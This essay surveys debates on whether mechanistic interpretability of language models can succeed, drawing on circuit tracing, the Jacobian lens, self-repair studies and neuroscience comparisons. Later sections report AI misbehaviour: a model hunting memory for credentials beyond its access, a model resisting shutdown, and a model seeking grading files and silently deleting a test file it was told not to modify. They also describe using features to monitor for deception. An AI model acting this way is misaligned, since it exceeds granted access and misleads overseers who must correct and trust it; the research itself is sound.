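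Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained how a small transformer adds numbers from 0 to 112, going back to 0 after 112. At each of five frequencies *w*, the network turns the numbers *a* and *b* into the angles *wa* and *wb*. It combines them using a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and a matching one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. When the network adds up the scores from all five frequencies, those for wrong answers largely cancel out. Removing these frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance.

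Commercial language models are much larger and do far more than one task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, study them by building a replacement model that uses millions of features in place of the original's neurons. For a given prompt, they trace which active features affect which others and discard the least important, leaving a graph of the steps from prompt to answer. Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, and they test it by intervening on the original.

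Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. A second path went directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

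Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Working with a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement for it predicted the same next word as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest words. The method also does not explain why a model moves information from one position in the text to another.

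In July 2026 Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a less computationally demanding tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate a Jacobian, a table of how tiny changes in the layer's activations would change the final layer's activations at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts to separate a general tendency to say a word from the word's role in one sentence. Applying this average to a layer's activations gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later.

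Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the model's activation space, so the researchers measured how far the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant". When they swapped these two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

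In 50 such two-step questions with randomly chosen swaps, the new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is strong evidence, because damaging the model would hardly ever produce the predicted word. Swapping the animals also worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model does use the animal to find the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

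A harder test was whether one swap would work for many questions. Replacing the model's "France" with "China" should make the model give China's capital, language and continent. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

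Some abilities did not depend on the words in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part of its activations that the lens can describe. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The part of the activations that the lens can describe never accounted for more than 10% of their variation. The lens also covers only concepts that are a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

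*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, accepts the main claims but expects the lens to have limited practical use, mostly for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the research as inspired by the neuroscientific theory that the brain has a global workspace, a small store of information that many of its processes can use. They see several close similarities between the findings and the theory.

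### Neuroscience's own record

Others dispute the pessimists' account of neuroscience itself. The commenter from neuroscience suggested that the Blue Brain Project, another large attempt at brain simulation, may have been an ordinary case of mismanagement and hype, and thought that understanding of the brain had improved vastly in twenty years. Research on the circuits for touch in the worm and walking in the fly supports this. But Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuroscientists have become much better at recording the brain over the past decade and still lack a theory that links its computations to intelligent behaviour. That is a problem for optimism that rests mainly on complete recordings.

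*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* argues that people could build AI systems that perform well and are much easier to interpret than current ones. One claim made in its defence, in the discussion of the post, was that brains are already easier to interpret than current networks, since experimenters in the 1960s had some success with wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. If that is right, it supports the hope that people can design more interpretable networks, but it would also make neuroscience's slow progress a stronger reason for pessimism about current ones.

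*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays* (2026), an attendee's account of the Cosyne neuroscience conference in Lisbon, reports that Olah took the opposite view in his keynote. He said that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if people cannot figure out the models, they probably cannot figure out the brain either. The attendee agreed, because researchers can freeze and reset a model and run far more tests on it than on a mouse, but thought Olah had misjudged an audience that wants to understand animals. On whether a neuroscientist can understand a chatbot, the attendee's answer is "Maybe?" If Olah is right, failure to understand brains is much weaker evidence about models than failure to understand models would be about brains.

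### Where brains are easier

Brains do have some advantages. The substantia nigra, a region that helps control movement, is in much the same place and does much the same job in different people and even different species. Neurons can strengthen or weaken their connections, but their long fibres mostly stay where they grew before birth. What neuroscientists learn about a region in one person is therefore likely to be true of others. In a language model, training can put the same function in one place, in several, or across many layers, and training the model again may put it somewhere else.

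This difference is easy to exaggerate, since a network's wiring is fixed too, and changing its weights alone can make it do very different things. The same may be true of parts of the brain. But even simple networks vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings produced networks that add in qualitatively different ways from the one that Nanda and colleagues explained. The paper proposes that they all share a more abstract algorithm. If this is right, an explanation of one network may still apply to others, though not unit by unit.

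AI companies also replace their models within months, while biologists have studied the same species of worm for half a century. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it. By July 2026 their colleagues at Anthropic were working on other models, for which the old features would have been no use. The Jacobian lens takes little enough computation to recalculate for each new model, and some findings have also held in newer models. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half the poems they examined, features for a rhyming word were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the line. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of planning in a newer model. When they swapped the planned word "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

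## Whether unlimited intervention leads to understanding

Optimists and pessimists agree that researchers can do almost anything they like to an artificial network, but disagree about how much researchers will learn from it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside a model, they already had a guess about what the model was using "spider" for, and its answer of six legs confirmed the guess. Many interventions are less informative because they change the output in a way that fits several explanations.

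### From knowing that a part matters to knowing what it does

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the job it does. Their example is the zebra finch, a songbird. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's singing at once, which suggests that the region produces the song. But birds that lose the region permanently soon sing normally again. Hu and colleagues argue that sudden silencing also upsets the circuits that the region feeds into, so the experiment does not isolate what the region itself does.

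Finches recover from other kinds of damage too. *The Song Must Go On* reports the effects of cutting through a song region called HVC on both sides of the brain in five birds. Their songs became slower and somewhat distorted, but the distortions disappeared within days. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently muting HVC's inhibitory neurons made the song unrecognisable by the tenth day. The song later recovered, although the activity of the neurons returned only partly to normal. If a bird can produce the same song from different activity, it is hard to say what any one pattern of activity is for.

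Language models also compensate for damage, but they do it immediately. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. The weights stayed the same, so the compensation did not come from relearning. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so it does not depend on training with missing parts.

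Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later parts of a model compensate for the loss of an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. They calculated how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next word, then replaced its output with its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. This happened to many heads on ordinary text, but the amount varied widely even for the same head. Later parts might make up almost nothing on one word and more than the whole loss on another, so that the model did better without the head. Judging heads only by what happens when they are missing would therefore badly underrate some of them.

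Some of this compensation happens without another part taking over the missing head's job. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller overall, so this step scales up everything else, including the other parts' support for the correct word. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced another share to heads that lower the scores of words the model is about to repeat. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, disabling three heads that copy the right name left two of these suppressing heads with less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation.

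These are discoveries about roles. They support the optimists because the researchers needed to know what each attention head contributed before the damage and what every later part did after it, and nobody can measure that in a finch's brain.

Results from larger models are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model that lacked the credentials it needed to submit some code and searched the computer's memory for them. A sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Suppressing the feature made the search less common, and the model carried on with the task by ordinary means, as one would expect if the feature drove bad behaviour. But strongly amplifying it also made the search less common, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other situations, moderate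 amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and something like disapproval of it. An experimenter who had tried only suppression or only amplification, at one strength, would have reached a simpler and probably wrong conclusion.

Interventions can also make one part of a network look responsible for something it does not do. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, calls these errors "localization illusions". Researchers have also changed a model's output in specific ways by altering weights outside the part that intervention experiments had picked out.

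Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave a related example in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the researchers had rewritten the stored fact. But if someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. According to Nanda, the edit left the old fact in place and added a new one strong enough to drown out everything else. This matters for safety because a model that no longer seems able to explain how to make a bioweapon may still contain the suppressed knowledge, and people with full control of the model can undo the suppression quite easily.

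Hu and colleagues recommend saying exactly what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting what disturbing it should and should not change. They describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement, while an area on each side of the brain prepared for it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. So each side can maintain the preparation by itself and restore it in the other. Similarly, *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, reports that permanently destroying either of two regions impairs eye movements only briefly, while destroying both does lasting harm. Silencing one part at a time would not have revealed either arrangement.

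### How many experiments would be enough

A network with *n* parts has 2ⁿ sets of parts that a researcher could silence, so testing them all soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. There are about a million sets for 20 parts and 8 × 10⁹⁰ for 302, the number of neurons in the worm. The Transmitter's essay treats this as a barrier to understanding circuits, since in the worst case, fully understanding a circuit takes a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Settling for an approximate understanding does not avoid the problem.

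Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits of various kinds, such as the smallest one that produces a given behaviour. For many kinds, they proved that no efficient method works on every network, given a standard assumption in computer science. Often no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation. This is a problem for optimists because the proofs already assume complete knowledge of the network.

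A worst-case result does not establish how hard a typical network is to understand, though. If a network has 300 parts and its behaviour fails only when a particular 15 are all silenced, experiments that leave any of the 15 working give no clue to which parts matter. But if the 300 parts form 30 groups of ten, and parts in different groups do not affect each other, testing every combination within each group takes 30 × 2¹⁰ = 30,720 experiments, which a computer can easily run on a small network. If no parts interact at all, 300 experiments are enough.

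Trained networks probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have a structure that makes the problem easier, but think the evidence so far is against it. McGrath and colleagues found some evidence for it, since disabling a layer usually affected only a small number of later layers. But compensation is itself an interaction between parts. It would help to silence random groups of parts in a large model and see how well the effects of silencing each part alone predict the result. If they predict it well for a behaviour, the exponential number of combinations hardly matters there.

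Researchers can also ask less demanding questions, and Adolfi and colleagues found that some of these have efficient solutions. Suppose a researcher removes parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the behaviour survives, and stops when no other part can be removed. With 302 parts, this takes at most 302 + 301 + … + 1 = 45,753 tests. The remaining circuit works, but a smaller one may exist. If two parts back each other up, the researcher will discard one without learning that it could have replaced the other.

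Such shortcuts make the answer depend on choices that should not matter. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding that one popular method produced markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. The paper proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the set of examples changes within certain limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also looks for methods with provable guarantees. Stability is useful, but it does not show that a circuit is correct.

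### Whether a short explanation exists

Even if researchers could run every experiment, the resulting explanation might be too long for anyone to follow. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, it should have been possible to build a much smaller model. Leaving out the details isn't safe either, because they include the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones.

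Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, had made a similar argument using games. (Kording also co-wrote the microprocessor study.) There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet three rules are enough to avoid ever losing. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs do. Lillicrap and Kording think most knowledge of the world is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and we cannot work these facts out from a few principles. A network that has learned many such facts will be hard to summarise.

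On this argument, the obstacle is the world's complexity, which better tools will not remove. But the argument is much stronger against explaining everything a model does than against explaining one behaviour. The formula that Nanda and colleagues found for addition is far shorter than the list of weights that carries it out, so we can't infer the length of an explanation from the size of the network. Addition is admittedly a simple task, closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go, and safety depends on whether the worrying behaviours also have short explanations. There may be a short account of how a model detects that it is being tested, even if there is none of what it has learned about balloons.

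Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. They would look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and use these patterns to control the model. Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview offer some support for this approach. Amplifying patterns for caution and perfectionism made destructive actions rarer, while amplifying patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed made them more common, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting. Lillicrap and Kording are less hopeful about such summaries, at least for brains. Temperature summarises a gas well because its atoms are all alike, whereas each brain cell may be unique.

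They suggest studying how networks learn instead. The architecture, the objective and the learning rule fit into a few pages of code, and people understand them. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that people have failed to predict many of the models' abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture alone.

Still, studying training sometimes works where studying features does not. Anthropic tried to find out why the later stages of training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common in Mythos Preview, but it struggled to attribute the changes to particular features, partly because the features' effects also changed during training. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands turned up examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which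 calls interpretability "largely a qualitative science", expresses the hope that a theory of learning will explain how and why mechanisms form, a view that makes the two approaches interdependent.

There may also be more than one explanation. Hu and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can learn different features. This would be a serious problem if features were supposed to be the model's real building blocks. The usual reply is that something more general stays the same. Two people can map a town using different axes, one pair running north and east and the other north-east and north-west, and still agree about where everything is. Similarly, research that Hu and colleagues cite found that individual features varied between autoencoders, but the subspaces they covered, the equivalent of the map's surface, were reproducible. Other studies found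 that circuits carried out much the same algorithm at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, even when the parts involved had changed.

This reply preserves the idea that there is something stable to find. But features were attractive because each was supposed to stand for one concept that people could name, and a subspace may not correspond to one. Algorithms are more promising if an explanation developed on one network correctly predicts the results of interventions on another.

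### How much understanding is needed, and how soon

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, according to Wiblin, he thought this most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no way to reach a deep and reliable understanding before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. He now saw a high chance that interpretability would be a moderate success, where he had earlier seen a low chance of an enormous one. Identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would be a real help if other safeguards covered the gaps. Wiblin objected that the deception might be in the part nobody understands. Nanda thinks no safety method can rule this out, and that catching deceptive models with even moderate reliability would be very valuable.

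Some practical questions can be answered without looking inside the model. Nanda's team investigated a model that sometimes prevented people from shutting it down while it was working on maths problems. The researchers first read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting. Nanda called this slightly embarrassing for the more sophisticated techniques. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that one such technique, sparse autoencoders, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that Google DeepMind gave it a lower priority in March 2025.

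A year later, Anthropic was using features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. It chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which one of them was unusually active. In one transcript, flagged because a feature for strategic manipulation was active, the model searched for files that would show how its work was graded. This kind of monitoring can work even if nobody knows the circuit behind a feature, because the feature only has to be active at the right times.

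The autoencoder can also miss things. In another episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any, and did not mention this in its report. The autoencoder showed no sign that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. Descriptions from an earlier version of the model, trained to put activations into words, showed such signs in about a tenth of the transcript. These descriptions sometimes include invented details, but Anthropic was inclined to believe them here because the signs were so frequent. It suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

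Whether interpretability is fast enough may depend on how much of this work AI can take over. Both sides in the discussion of *The limited upside of interpretability* doubted that neuroscience's pace would be enough if powerful AI came soon. Interpretability has also been slow at times. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task. Those neurons explained the model's performance less well when the task's format changed slightly.

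AI already does some routine interpretability work. For Mythos Preview, a system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which a feature was active for a harmless reason, such as a character in a story behaving badly. People then read the most worrying of the rest. This saves a lot of reading, but it is far from working out a mechanism. Lillicrap and Kording suggested in 2019 that humans might never understand networks trained on complex tasks, but that some future AI might. If so, people would have to judge the AI's explanations by whether they correctly predict the effects of interventions.

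Faster research would not necessarily help interpretability catch up, since AI systems that speed up interpretability research can also speed up the development of new models. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not yet compressing two years of AI progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.
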